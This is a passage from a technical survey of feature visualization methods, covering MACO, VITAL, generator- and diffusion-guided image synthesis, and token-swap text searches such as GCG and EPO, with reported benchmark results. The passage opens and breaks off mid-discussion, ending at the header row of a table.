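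This weighting changes how fast the search moves in each direction, but every image is still possible because each corresponds to some $z$. The weight applies once when the gradient passes from the image $x$ back to $z$, and again when the change in $z$ is converted to a change in $x$. With plain gradient ascent, a wave with weight 0.1 therefore changes 100 times more slowly than one with weight 1. Broad shapes form first, and the search may settle on a different local maximum, an image that no small change would improve.

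It is unclear whether this makes the final image more realistic. *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al.) notes that plain ascent keeps improving the longer it runs, which suggests that the weights only save time. However, the weights seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns when no other constraints were used.

Without weights, plain gradient ascent takes the same path in Fourier coordinates as in pixels, because the Fourier transform preserves distances up to a constant. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier form itself with suppressing noise, but the update they describe has no weights. If their code follows that update, the improvement probably comes from the random transformations they also use.

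### MACO: natural magnitudes, free phases

Weighted Fourier searches worked on the networks of 2017 but often fail on newer ones. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) applied one to a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model does tokens. Averaged over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the resulting images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. The researchers did not see this excess with the older networks LeNet and VGG. Checkerboards in the gradient can't be the whole explanation, because VGG has layers that skip positions and a standard ViT has no overlapping filters.

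Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of each frequency. Every wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets the magnitudes $r$ to their averages over ImageNet and searches only over the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[f\left(\tau\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\right)\right)\right]$$

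The idea is based on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase. Optimizing only the phase halves the number of values to optimize and removes the need to choose a penalty weight. The transformations $\tau$ are random crops, which cover about a quarter of the image on average, and a little random noise. MACO also produces a transparency map, which averages the size of each pixel's gradient over the search and hides areas that hardly mattered.

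The phases can still arrange the waves into almost anything, including repeated fragments, but the image as a whole can't have an unusual spectrum. For example, MACO can't fill an image with fine regular stripes, even for a neuron that detects them, because this would concentrate the energy in a few frequencies. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may have to depart from the natural spectrum, and that their metrics would then penalize it.

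The MACO paper compared MACO with the weighted Fourier search and a search in pixels, using 500 class images for each of three networks. MACO did slightly better than the Fourier search on Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones using a classifier's internal activations (lower is better): 231 against 250 for FlexiViT, 242 against 258 for ViT, and 313 against 318 for ResNetV2. The distance from each image to the nearest real images of its class was 19% to 40% lower for MACO.

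The biggest difference was in how well other networks recognised the images. When the images were generated from ResNetV2, six other classifiers assigned 82% to 97% of MACO's images to the intended class, compared with 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. This is good evidence that MACO's images contain features of the class and not just patterns specific to ResNetV2. However, the other classifiers were mostly trained on similar photographs and may share some of its shortcuts.

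The researchers also removed parts of MACO one after another, using FlexiViT:

| Version | Distance to real images | FID | Class logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MACO | 572 | 211.0 | 5.1 |
| Without transparency map | 618 | 208.1 | 5.1 |
| Also without crops | 680 | 299.2 | 8.2 |
| Also without noise | 707 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier search | 673 | 259.0 | 3.2 |
| Fourier search without transformations | 736 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

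The crops and the noise made the images more realistic but more than halved the logit. Without any transformations, MACO had a slightly worse FID than the Fourier search, but with them it was better on all three measures. Fixing the magnitudes therefore seems to help mainly when combined with transformations.

All these metrics apply only to output classes, where there are real images to compare with. They also measure how realistic the images are more than how well they explain the networks. In a separate experiment, though, MACO's images helped people predict the networks' behaviour.

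### VITAL: matching activations instead of maximizing them

Maximizing a channel's average activation encourages repetition. If an eye strongly activates the channel, ten eyes at different positions will raise the average more than one. *VITAL* avoids this by matching the activations of reference images instead.

It compares the activations by sort-matching. For each channel, it sorts the activations at all positions in each reference image, then averages the sorted lists over the reference images. The highest value in the averaged list becomes the target for the position with the highest activation in the generated image, the second-highest value becomes the target for the position with the second-highest activation, and so on. The loss is the mean squared difference between the generated image's activations and these targets.

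Suppose a channel has four positions and two reference images have sorted activations (0, 0, 1, 5) and (0, 2, 3, 7). Their average is (0, 1, 2, 6). If the generated image has activations (3, 5, 1, 4), the targets in the same order are (1, 6, 0, 2), and the loss is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 2.5. Reducing the loss raises the strongest activation and lowers the other three. An image that repeats a feature everywhere would therefore lose most of the copies, unless the reference images had as many.

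The loss doesn't depend on where in the image a channel is active, so it doesn't constrain how the parts are arranged. This probably explains some of the failures the paper reports, such as a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure and an ambulance that people found hard to interpret. VITAL also keeps some of the older constraints, namely jitter and small penalties on total variation and the size of pixel values.

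For a class, the references are 50 random training images of that class. For a neuron inside the network, they are the 50 training image patches that activate it most, each from a different image. For these neurons, VITAL also multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the target neuron's activation. For example, grass may activate many channels in photographs of animals but have little relevance to a neuron that detects ears.

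The paper compares VITAL with MACO, the weighted Fourier search and DeepInversion, an older method that maximizes a class's logit while also using statistics of the network's activations. To test whether the images are recognisable in general, the researchers showed them to CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text. These are some of the results, with FID computed from ResNet50's activations throughout:

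| Network | Images | Recognised by the network (%) | Recognised by CLIP (%) | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | Real photographs | – | 69.1 | – |
| ResNet50 | VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 58.8 |
| ResNet50 | DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | 35.8 |
| ResNet50 | MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 360.7 |
| ResNet50 | Fourier search | 21.3 | 6.7 | 422.4 |
| ViT-L-16 | Real photographs | – | 64.8 | – |
| ViT-L-16 | VITAL | 99.8 | 68.2 | 128.0 |
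| ViT-L-16 | MACO | 44.3 | 3.9 | 371.5 |
| ViT-L-16 | Fourier search | 25.3 | 1.7 | 447.6 |

CLIP's recognition of the images is the best evidence here because VITAL doesn't use CLIP. FID is close to what VITAL optimizes, since both compare a network's activations on generated and real images. DeepInversion has a lower FID than VITAL on ResNet50, yet CLIP recognised fewer than half as many of its images. The main paper describes VITAL's FID as more than ten times better than that of other methods, but its figures use each network's own activations. In *VITAL*'s supplement, which uses ResNet50's activations to compute FID for every network, VITAL's FID is 1.6 to 6 times lower than MACO's, depending on the network.

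MACO does much worse here than in its own paper. ResNet50 recognised only 29% of the MACO images optimized for its own logits, whereas Fel and colleagues found that even other classifiers recognised most of the images made for ResNetV2. The networks and image sizes differed, and size matters a lot, since ResNet50 recognised just 2% of MACO's images at 1,024 pixels. The comparison may therefore understate what MACO can do with better settings.

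For 90 neurons inside ResNet50, the researchers compared the generated images with the 50 real images that activated each neuron most. The probability that a generated image activated the neuron more strongly than one of these real images was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier search and 0.26 for MACO. The Fourier search and MACO usually fell short of the real images even though they try to maximize the activation, while VITAL, which doesn't, roughly equalled them.

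### Do the references decide the result?

Matching reference images can bring back correlations from the dataset, such as the snow in photographs of huskies. When the target is a class, VITAL's loss doesn't include that class's logit, so the search will add the snow whether or not the "husky" output depends on it. The VITAL paper objects to generators because one can't tell which parts of an image come from the generator and which from the network, but reference images raise the same problem.

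Relevance is the paper's best solution, because it gives little weight to channels that don't affect the target. For the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, using relevance produced an image that showed mainly the cap and the colour of its spores instead of a whole mushroom. However, the paper's main class images don't use relevance. The researchers acknowledge that people find whole objects easier to understand, but that the version with relevance is closer to the network's actual reasoning.

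They also tested how much the choice of references matters. References from the test set, which the network had not seen in training, worked almost as well, with CLIP recognising 62% of the images instead of 67%. Adding 20 images from outside the class to the references lowered CLIP's recognition rate to 47%, but ResNet50 still recognised 99.9%. The network's own accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the references were appropriate. References chosen regardless of class or activation produced incoherent results.

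These tests show that VITAL tolerates some bad references, but the objection still stands. If anything, the failure with random references confirms that much of the content comes from the selection of references. A more direct test would be to stamp every reference with a visible mark that doesn't affect the target neuron's activation, then check whether the mark appears in the generated image.

The objection also applies to neurons with several meanings. For channel 485 of ResNet50, the researchers sorted real image patches into clusters and generated an image from each. One showed a burrito and another the body of a dog. These images are clearer than a single image that mixes the two, but the clustering had already separated the meanings, so the generated images illustrate that finding but add little evidence for it.

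### Constraints in recent work

The older constraints are still commonly used, usually several at a time. Flovik combines both penalties with random shifts, rotations and rescaling. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) searches in the Fourier domain with corrected colours, and adds transformations, random noise and a total variation penalty with squared differences. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses rotation, rescaling and cropping to visualize directions that represent concepts such as "boat". In neuroscience, *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) combines a Fourier search with random crops to find images that a model of brain scans predicts will activate a chosen part of the human visual cortex. All four use random transformations, and two penalize total variation.

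The best constraints depend on the target pattern. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned them separately for single channels of Stable Diffusion and for SAE latents in the same layer. They optimized the compressed version of an image that the model works with, rather than its pixels. A total variation penalty and a blurred gradient improved the images for single channels, but both made the images for SAE latents worse. A penalty that kept the mean and variance of the compressed image near their usual values improved the images for SAE latents.

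For one latent, stronger random transformations turned a muddy texture into cables, which also appeared in real images that activated the latent. With weaker transformations, the latent might have seemed to have no clear meaning. The starting image mattered even more, because every search that started from random noise ended in noise. The researchers instead started from images that the model had produced with the target pattern artificially strengthened. They judged the results by eye on a few channels and latents, so the exact settings may not carry over to other models.

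Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that better constraints can't solve the whole problem because the search looks for a single best image. Even with a perfect measure of probability, the most probable image need not look like a typical one. If a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, which will almost certainly never occur. Under penalties on large pixel values and total variation, the most "realistic" image is blank. The researchers instead propose sampling many images from a distribution that stays close to natural images but favours those with high activation. This requires a model of natural images, which simple penalties don't provide.

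## Images drawn from a generative model

Smoothness and a natural spectrum are only two of the properties that photographs share. A network trained to generate images learns many more, including some that would be hard to write as a penalty, such as how a bird's head joins its body. One can therefore search for an input to the generator that makes it produce an image with a high activation of the target pattern. The results look much more realistic than those obtained with pixel-level constraints. However, the generator may also add details that have no effect on the target pattern, such as a branch beside a bird, which makes it harder to tell what the image reveals about the network being studied.

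### Searching over codes

A generator $G$ turns a code $z$, which is a list of numbers, into an image $G(z)$. The search changes only the code:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \left[\, f(G(z)) - \lambda \|z\| \,\right]$$

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues proposed this method in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). Their generator turned a code of 4,096 numbers into an image of about 155,000 numbers. To get the gradient, the program works backwards through the network to the image, as in a pixel search, and then through the generator to the code. Each number in the code affects many pixels, so one step can change the shape or colour of a whole object.

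The generator was trained to reconstruct photographs from their codes, the 4,096 activations they produce in a later layer of an image classifier called CaffeNet. Training rewarded images that resembled the original in both their pixels and their CaffeNet activations, and that a second network could not distinguish from real photographs. The generator produces good images only from codes similar to those used in training, so the search slightly penalizes large codes and keeps each activation within a range typical of real photographs. Limiting the range improved the images substantially.

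Codes from CaffeNet's earlier layers led to repeated fragments, much like the scattered pieces of pepper in pixel searches. Each number in such a code describes a small area, so the search has to adjust each area with no information about whether the image should contain one robin or four. In the later layer, each number depends on the whole image, and the search produced coherent objects.

The same generator could draw ballrooms and jail cells for a network that classifies places, although the generator had not been trained on those classes. It did worse on networks whose architecture differed from CaffeNet's, and it drew human and animal faces badly. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognizable its image was, so a good-looking image is not evidence that it activates the neuron strongly.

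Images for the same class also looked much alike. For "cardoon", a plant related to the artichoke, nearly all were close-ups against a green background. The nine training photographs with the highest activations looked like this too, but other photographs of cardoons were more varied.

### Separate terms for realism, activation and noise

To get more variety, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, treated the search as sampling. Instead of looking for one best image, they wanted to draw many images with probability proportional to $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. Here $p(x)$ is how probable the image is among real images, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $y$. Each step is

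$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a\,\nabla \log p(x_t) + b\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x_t) + c\,n_t$$

Here $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the image, and $n_t$ is random noise. The $a$ term moves the image towards a more typical one, the $b$ term moves it towards a higher class probability, and the noise keeps the search moving between different images. Older methods are special cases of this rule. Setting $(a, b, c)$ to (0, 1, 0) gives the unconstrained search that produces fooling images, and setting it to ($\lambda$, 1, 0) with a simple formula for $p(x)$ gives a search with a penalty on large pixel values.

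Maximizing a class's probability instead of its raw output also makes the images more specific. Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that maximizing the raw "hartebeest" output is likely to activate the "impala" output strongly too, because the two antelopes look similar.

No one can compute $p(x)$ for photographs, but the update needs only its gradient, which a denoiser can provide. A denoiser $R$ is a network trained to remove random noise from images. If the noise has a small variance $\sigma^2$, then

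$$\nabla \log p(x) \approx \frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

The denoiser removes whatever looks unlike a photograph, so its corrections point towards more probable images. For example, if it changes a pixel from 0.9 to 0.8, the realism term lowers that pixel.

This worked poorly on pixels, so Nguyen and colleagues applied the same update to the generator's codes. In their best version, the denoiser generated an image from a code and then used CaffeNet to recover the code from that image. The noise multiplier was $10^{-17}$, so the noise term can't explain why the images were much more varied than before. They attribute the improvement to the learned realism term, but the images became generic if its multiplier was too large.

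They also applied the method to a hidden neuron that earlier work had identified as a face detector. The samples included human and dog faces, but also the windows of a house and something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. A search for a single image would have missed most of this range.

A generator can still produce fooling images. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a captioning network, some samples scored highly for a caption even though people could not recognize anything in them.

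### Guiding a diffusion model

Later methods mostly use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each step until an image remains. At step $t$, the model predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in the current image $x_t$. This gives an estimate of the finished image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ rises from near 0 to 1 as the image becomes clearer. To steer the process, one computes the target's activation on the estimate $\hat{x}_0$, since most networks have only seen clean images, and takes its gradient with respect to $x_t$. The method then adjusts the predicted noise:

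$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon - \lambda\, g$$

where $g$ is the gradient scaled to length 1 and $\lambda$ is the strength of the guidance. Suppose that $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, a pixel has the value 1.0 and its predicted noise is 0.5. The estimate for the finished pixel is $(1.0 - 0.6 \times 0.5)/0.8 = 0.875$. If a brighter pixel would raise the activation, the guidance might lower the predicted noise to 0.4, which raises the estimate to 0.95. The diffusion model then continues from the altered image and corrects anything that looks unnatural. Neither network needs retraining, unlike in FeatInv, which trains a model to draw images from activations.

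In *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (2023), Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues used this rule to study real neurons. They had recordings from 1,244 neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual cortex, and networks that predict how strongly each neuron responds to an image. An image may maximize the prediction because of a quirk in the network that the neuron doesn't share. To test for this, they generated images for one network and measured the responses that other networks predicted.

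They used two architectures, one built on an image classifier and one that used an attention mechanism and was trained on the recordings alone. The table shows the average predicted response over 90 neurons. Gradient ascent here means a pixel search with a blurred gradient.

| Images generated for | Method | Response, same architecture | Response, other architecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier-based model | Gradient ascent | 11.43 | 5.51 |
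| Classifier-based model | Guided diffusion | 11.76 | 6.53 |
| Attention model | Gradient ascent | 7.59 | 4.42 |
| Attention model | Guided diffusion | 10.56 | 5.50 |

When tested on the architecture they were not made for, the images from guided diffusion produced responses 19% and 24% higher than those from gradient ascent. This suggests that the diffusion model kept the search away from some quirks of the individual networks, though not all of them. The attention model's response was 6.53 for images made for the classifier-based model, compared with 10.56 for images made for its own architecture.

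Guided diffusion took 46 seconds per image, compared with 219 seconds for gradient ascent. Speed matters because researchers want to show the images to the same animal while they can still record from the same neurons. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues did not do this, so their results show that the images transfer between models, but not whether they transfer to the brain. With the classifier-based model, the method failed on 3 of the 90 neurons, which they attributed to overly strong guidance.

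Guidance strength sets the balance between activation and realism. Stronger guidance raised the predicted response up to a point, after which the response levelled off or fell. With weak guidance, the images were closer to the photographs that activate each neuron most, and they excited the neurons about as much as the best photograph did.

Zhou and colleagues use almost the same procedure to draw samples for SAE latents of DINOv3, a network trained on photographs. They aim for the distribution

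$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta f(x)}$$

This distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p(x)$ of all distributions with the same average activation. If two images are equally natural and one has an activation 4 higher, that image is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable when $\beta = 0.5$.

Sampling images at several activation strengths can show more than searching only for the maximum. For one latent, images with high activations showed a tennis ball, which is all a search for the maximum would have found, while images with lower activations mostly showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court.

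In a blind test on 100 latents, four people rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly sets of four images showed a common concept. Their scores averaged about 2.9 for guided diffusion, 2.0 for MACO, which fixes an image's frequency spectrum, and 1.8 for DiffExplainer, which optimizes a text prompt for a diffusion model. All four rated guided diffusion highest, but one rated MACO almost as highly (2.77 against 2.90).

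### Optimizing the prompt

Many diffusion models generate images from a text prompt, which they first convert into lists of numbers called embeddings. *DiG-IN* (2023) jointly optimizes the prompt's embedding, the starting noise, and the embedding of an empty prompt, which the model uses as a baseline to strengthen the effect of the real prompt. It passes the gradient back through the whole denoising process, so the target network can be given the finished image instead of an estimate of it.

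*DiG-IN* used a generative model to study spurious cues, which accompany a class in the training data without being part of it. It started from a real photograph, found the noise and embeddings that reproduce it, and changed them to raise or lower the activation of one neuron. For a neuron linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation made the sandy background more prominent and lowering it removed the sand. Changing the activation of a neuron linked to "prairie chicken" had the same effect on dry grass. Earlier work had already marked both neurons as spurious, and these images confirmed that and showed what the cues were. An older method that altered pixels directly had produced images too extreme to show the cues clearly.

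An optimized embedding usually corresponds to no actual words. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, restrict the search to prompts that people can read:

1. A sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …" contains blanks, and the language model BERT fills them in.
2. A vector of 768 numbers, placed before the sentence, influences which words BERT chooses.
3. The diffusion model Stable Diffusion draws an image from the completed sentence, and the classifier processes it.
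4. The gradient of the activation passes back through all these networks to the vector, which is the only thing that changes.

A choice between words has no gradient, so the method uses the Gumbel-softmax, a randomized choice that a gradient can pass through. But the gradient was often too weak to be useful when it reached the vector. So for each blank, the method tracks the word with the best average activation so far and trains the vector to make BERT choose it. The search takes about ten minutes per class.

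*DEXTER*'s clearest result is on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. The search for words that activate a classifier's "land bird" output returned "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and the search for "water bird" returned "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor", none of which names a bird. The researchers used these words to pick out the training photographs with unusual backgrounds, and trained a new classifier to do well on those too. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 90.5%. On a dataset of faces, the words for "blonde" included "woman" and "girl", and a similar correction raised accuracy on the worst group, blonde men, from 47.7% to 91.3%. These gains on real photographs are good evidence that the words described real faults in the classifiers.

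The method has also been useful for individual features. It visualized the five features that matter most for the "dog sled" class in a ResNet50 classifier, and none of them involved a sled.

However, relying on words limits the images a method can produce. Zhou and colleagues tried *DEXTER* on a DINOv3 latent that responds to wing-like patterns. Its best image reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. This was a single latent, but many latents may respond to textures and shapes that no short phrase describes.

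### Latents inside the diffusion model itself

Unlike the methods described so far, which use a diffusion model to study another network, latent visualization by optimization is a way to study the diffusion model itself. Szokalski and Modrzejewski published the method in May 2026. It searches for an image that activates a chosen SAE latent in one layer of Stable Diffusion during denoising.

A latent may do different things early and late in the denoising process, so the method finds up to three steps at which the latent is most often among the strongest. It runs a separate search for each step, starting from an image generated with the latent strengthened. At every iteration, the method can add the amount of noise that the model expects at that step before measuring the activation and improving the noise-free image. Adding noise improved the results for some latents and worsened them for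 others, so the researchers tried the search with and without it.

Generated images can reveal a pattern that is hard to spot in dataset examples, as they did for latent 9984. The real images that activated this latent had no object or texture in common. The generated images consistently showed strokes running from top left to bottom right, and reached activations of up to 10.6, compared with 3 to 4 in normal use. The real images share this diagonal too, but it is noticeable only when one knows to look for it. The starting images had no consistent diagonal, so the search must have added it.

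### Which details come from the generator?

Suppose a generator takes a single number $z$ as its code and can only draw two pixels of equal brightness, $(z, z)$. If a unit responds to the left pixel alone, the search brightens both, and the right pixel seems to matter when it doesn't. If a unit computes the right pixel minus the left, its activation is zero for every code, so the search can never find the edge that the unit detects. Real generators can mislead in both ways, because they add details that usually occur together and can't draw some images.

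Zhou and colleagues found that images can show quite different things while activating a latent about equally. They kept the latent's activation between 16 and 18 and added a second reward for matching a fixed text. As they increased this reward, the content of the images changed. Without the text, the diffusion model probably determines the content that the activation doesn't.

The same problem appears in *DEXTER*'s results. Carnemolla and colleagues compared its optimized prompts with prompts that only named the class. For 15 classes that the classifier recognizes by the object itself, it assigned an average of 86 out of 100 images to the class with the name alone and 88 with the optimized prompt. The classifier evidently recognizes Stable Diffusion's ordinary picture of a tiger, so we learn little about this particular classifier from a realistic tiger. For 15 classes with spurious cues,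 optimizing the prompt raised the average from 43 to 63, though the numbers varied widely between classes.

Another test used a classifier trained to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties, with mostly men in the younger group. A language model then wrote a report on the classifier's biases from captions of the generated images. The report first listed alleged biases towards certain skin tones and idealized faces, which no one had planted, and then mentioned men only as a "slight focus". The unplanted biases could have come from Stable Diffusion or from the language model. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of men and women, the language model reported no significant bias, so the method detected some difference between the two classifiers.

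The best reply to the objection is a test from the 2016 generator paper. Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered versions. They altered the photographs by cutting them into quarters and shuffling the pieces for the first classifier, swapping the colour channels for the second, and blurring the images for the third. With all three classifiers, the same generator produced cut-up objects, false colours and washed-out details for the altered classes, but often produced coherent objects in natural colours for the ordinary ones. Since the generator was the same, this difference must come from the classifiers.

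The researchers also investigated why some images lacked a complete object. Only 2% of the training photographs of school buses showed the whole bus in a standard view, and the generated images didn't show a whole bus either. When they moved those photographs into a separate class and retrained the network, images generated for the new class showed a complete bus with wheels and windows, so the generator had already been able to produce one.

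These tests show that images made with a generator can still reflect broad properties of what a network has learned. They can't establish whether the branch in a particular picture of a bird affects the pattern's activation; that requires changing one part of the procedure at a time.

The simplest check is to keep the same random seed and change the target. Szokalski and Modrzejewski found a house-like structure in an image for one channel of Stable Diffusion. The same structure appeared for unrelated channels with the same seed, so they concluded that it came from the seed.

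One can also keep the target and change the generator. Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on faces, and a score for image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They take this as a sign that a narrow generator distorts explanations, but the score doesn't measure whether faces appeared in the images for latents unrelated to faces. Comparing the content of the images would be more informative, because a detail that appears in images from two very different generators is more likely to come from the latent.

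*DiG-IN* generates images in pairs, using two searches that differ only in whether they raise or lower the neuron's activation. If sand appears in the first image and not in the second, the neuron probably responds to sand or to something that the diffusion model changes along with it. To test a single detail, Carnemolla and colleagues took the main visual cue from each of *DEXTER*'s reports and added it to the image prompt. The classifier's activation rose, which supports the idea that it responds to the cue, though Stable Diffusion may have changed other things in the image too.

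A finding from generated inputs is most secure when it also holds on real ones. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues generated videos for a network that recognizes human activities, and noticed that the frames didn't flow smoothly. They then shuffled the frames of a real video and found that the network's output hardly changed, so it wasn't using their order. *DiG-IN* also used real images to confirm errors it had found in a classifier based on CLIP.

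It is harder to tell what a generator has failed to draw. A low activation, such as *DEXTER*'s 1.4 on the wing latent, is one warning sign. But a high activation doesn't prove that nothing is missing, because the generator may have found one natural-looking way to activate a latent that also responds to something unnatural. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method. A pixel search can produce any image, so running one on the same latent may reveal what the generator left out.

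## Searching for text by swapping tokens

All the image methods change their input a little at a time, which isn't possible with tokens. However, a language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (768 in BERT), and a search can change these numbers gradually. The result is hard to turn back into text, so later methods swap whole tokens instead.

### Why gradient ascent fails on text

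Suppose that each embedding has two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that a neuron's activation is $a - 5|b|$, and that the search keeps $a$ at or below 1. Gradient ascent ends at (1, 0), where the activation is 1. If the vocabulary has two tokens, at (0.9, 0.3) and (0.2, 0), the first is closer to (1, 0), but its activation is −0.6, while the second token's is 0.2.

*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* used gradient ascent to optimize a single-word input vector for each of 924 neurons in BERT. The optimized vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron, found by trying all of the roughly 30,000 tokens in the vocabulary, averaged only 1.28. The cosine similarity between an optimized vector and the nearest word's embedding averaged 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit".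 For 99.7% of the neurons, some other word activated the neuron more than the nearest word did.

The paper interprets the gap between 42.5 and 1.28 as a sign that single words capture little of what a neuron encodes. But no text can produce the optimized vectors, so we may learn as little from their high activations as from those of the noise images that unrestricted searches produce.

### Mixtures of tokens

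Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried to make the search end at real words. At each position, their input was a weighted average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, such as 60% "dog" and 40% "cat", and gradient ascent changed the weights. They used the Gumbel-softmax, the same randomized choice as in *DEXTER*. As the Gumbel-softmax's temperature setting is lowered, the weight concentrates on one token. For example, without the randomness, two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 have weights of 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the higher-scoring token has more than 99.99% of the weight.

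This method was tested on Imaginet, a small model trained on image captions, by searching for five-word phrases. The phrases it found produced higher activations than the best ones from a large collection of similar text. For a neuron that helps to predict the word "race", the best existing phrase was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The search found "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", with an activation of 13.32, which suggests that the neuron responds to motorbike racing as well as horse racing.

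The same approach was unreliable on BERT. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) started from sentences that already activated a neuron strongly, but the search often ended with a lower activation than it started with. They found two likely reasons. In one run, the best word for the position they were changing was "hands", but it had very little weight in the mixture, and the falling temperature eliminated it. That left only three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron much. In another case, the word "for" activated a neuron strongly, but the words with the most similar embeddings did not. Bäuerle and Wexler suspect that some neurons are so specialized that gradient ascent has no gradual path to the right token.

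### The gradient-guided token swap

A search can avoid mixtures by replacing one whole token at a time and keeping the replacement if it helps. But a 12-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 allows 600,000 single swaps, and running the model on them all would take far too long for one small improvement.

The gradient provides a cheap estimate of what each swap would do. Write $e_j$ for the embedding at position $j$, $E_{\text{old}}$ for the embedding of the current token there, and $E_{\text{new}}$ for that of its replacement. The estimated change in activation is

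$$\Delta f \approx (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_j}$$

Running the model once forwards and once backwards gives the gradient at every position, and multiplication then gives an estimate of each swap's effect. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate for changing single letters in news articles.

For example, suppose that the current token is "cat", with the embedding (1, 0), and that the gradient at its position is (2, −1).

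| New token | Embedding | Estimated change | Actual change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 1.5, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| car | 3, 1 | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| the | 0, 1 | −3.0 | not tested |

The estimate for "car" is wrong because the gradient describes only small changes, and the embedding of "car" is far from that of "cat". The search therefore uses the estimates to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on some of them to measure their actual effects. Here it would test "dog" and "car" and keep "dog".

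Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used such a search to find words that help a language model do a task. They added the same few words to every film review and had the model RoBERTa fill in a blank at the end, which showed whether it treated the review as positive or negative. With the human-written ending "this movie was", RoBERTa was right 85.2% of the time. The search found the gibberish ending "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which raised this to 91.4%.

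Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), published in 2023, is the version that most later work builds on. To activate a neuron, it works as follows:

1. Start with a prompt, often of random tokens.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards to estimate the effect of every possible swap.
3. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the highest estimates.
4. Make a number of copies of the prompt. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from the shortlist.
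5. Run the model on all the copies and keep the one with the highest activation.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5.

With a shortlist of 512 tokens for each position, a 12-token prompt has 6,144 shortlisted swaps, and the search might test only 32 of them at each step. The search needs only a good swap rather than the best one, which helps because Cardoso and colleagues found the estimates to be noisy.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

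Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) uses the same swaps but also rewards fluency. For a prompt $x$ of $n$ tokens, it maximizes

$$L_\lambda(x) = f(x) - \lambda\, C(x), \qquad C(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a language model assigns to each token based on the tokens before it, and $C(x)$ is the prompt's mean cross-entropy. Step 2 uses the gradient of the whole formula, so the shortlists favour both tokens that fit the text and tokens that raise the activation. Thompson and colleagues studied Pythia-12B and also used it to measure fluency. A different model can measure fluency if it splits text into the same tokens, and the researchers found that using larger models for this led to prompts that were easier to understand.

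Since the best $\lambda$ varies between targets, EPO keeps a population of eight prompts, each with its own $\lambda$. The values range from 0.1 to 10, each about 1.9 times the previous one. At every iteration, EPO creates 32 children from each prompt by changing one token per child. For each $\lambda$, it then selects the highest-scoring child from all 256.

One child can fill several places in the population. Requiring a different child for each place made the results substantially worse. A child can also take over a place with a different $\lambda$ from its parent's, so a swap found with a $\lambda$ that gives fluency little weight may end up in a fluent prompt.

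To show the effect of $\lambda$, the table lists three of the prompts from one run on neuron 5 in layer 27, with their scores for three values of $\lambda$. The perplexity is $e^{C(x)}$.

| Prompt | Activation | Perplexity | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 10 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
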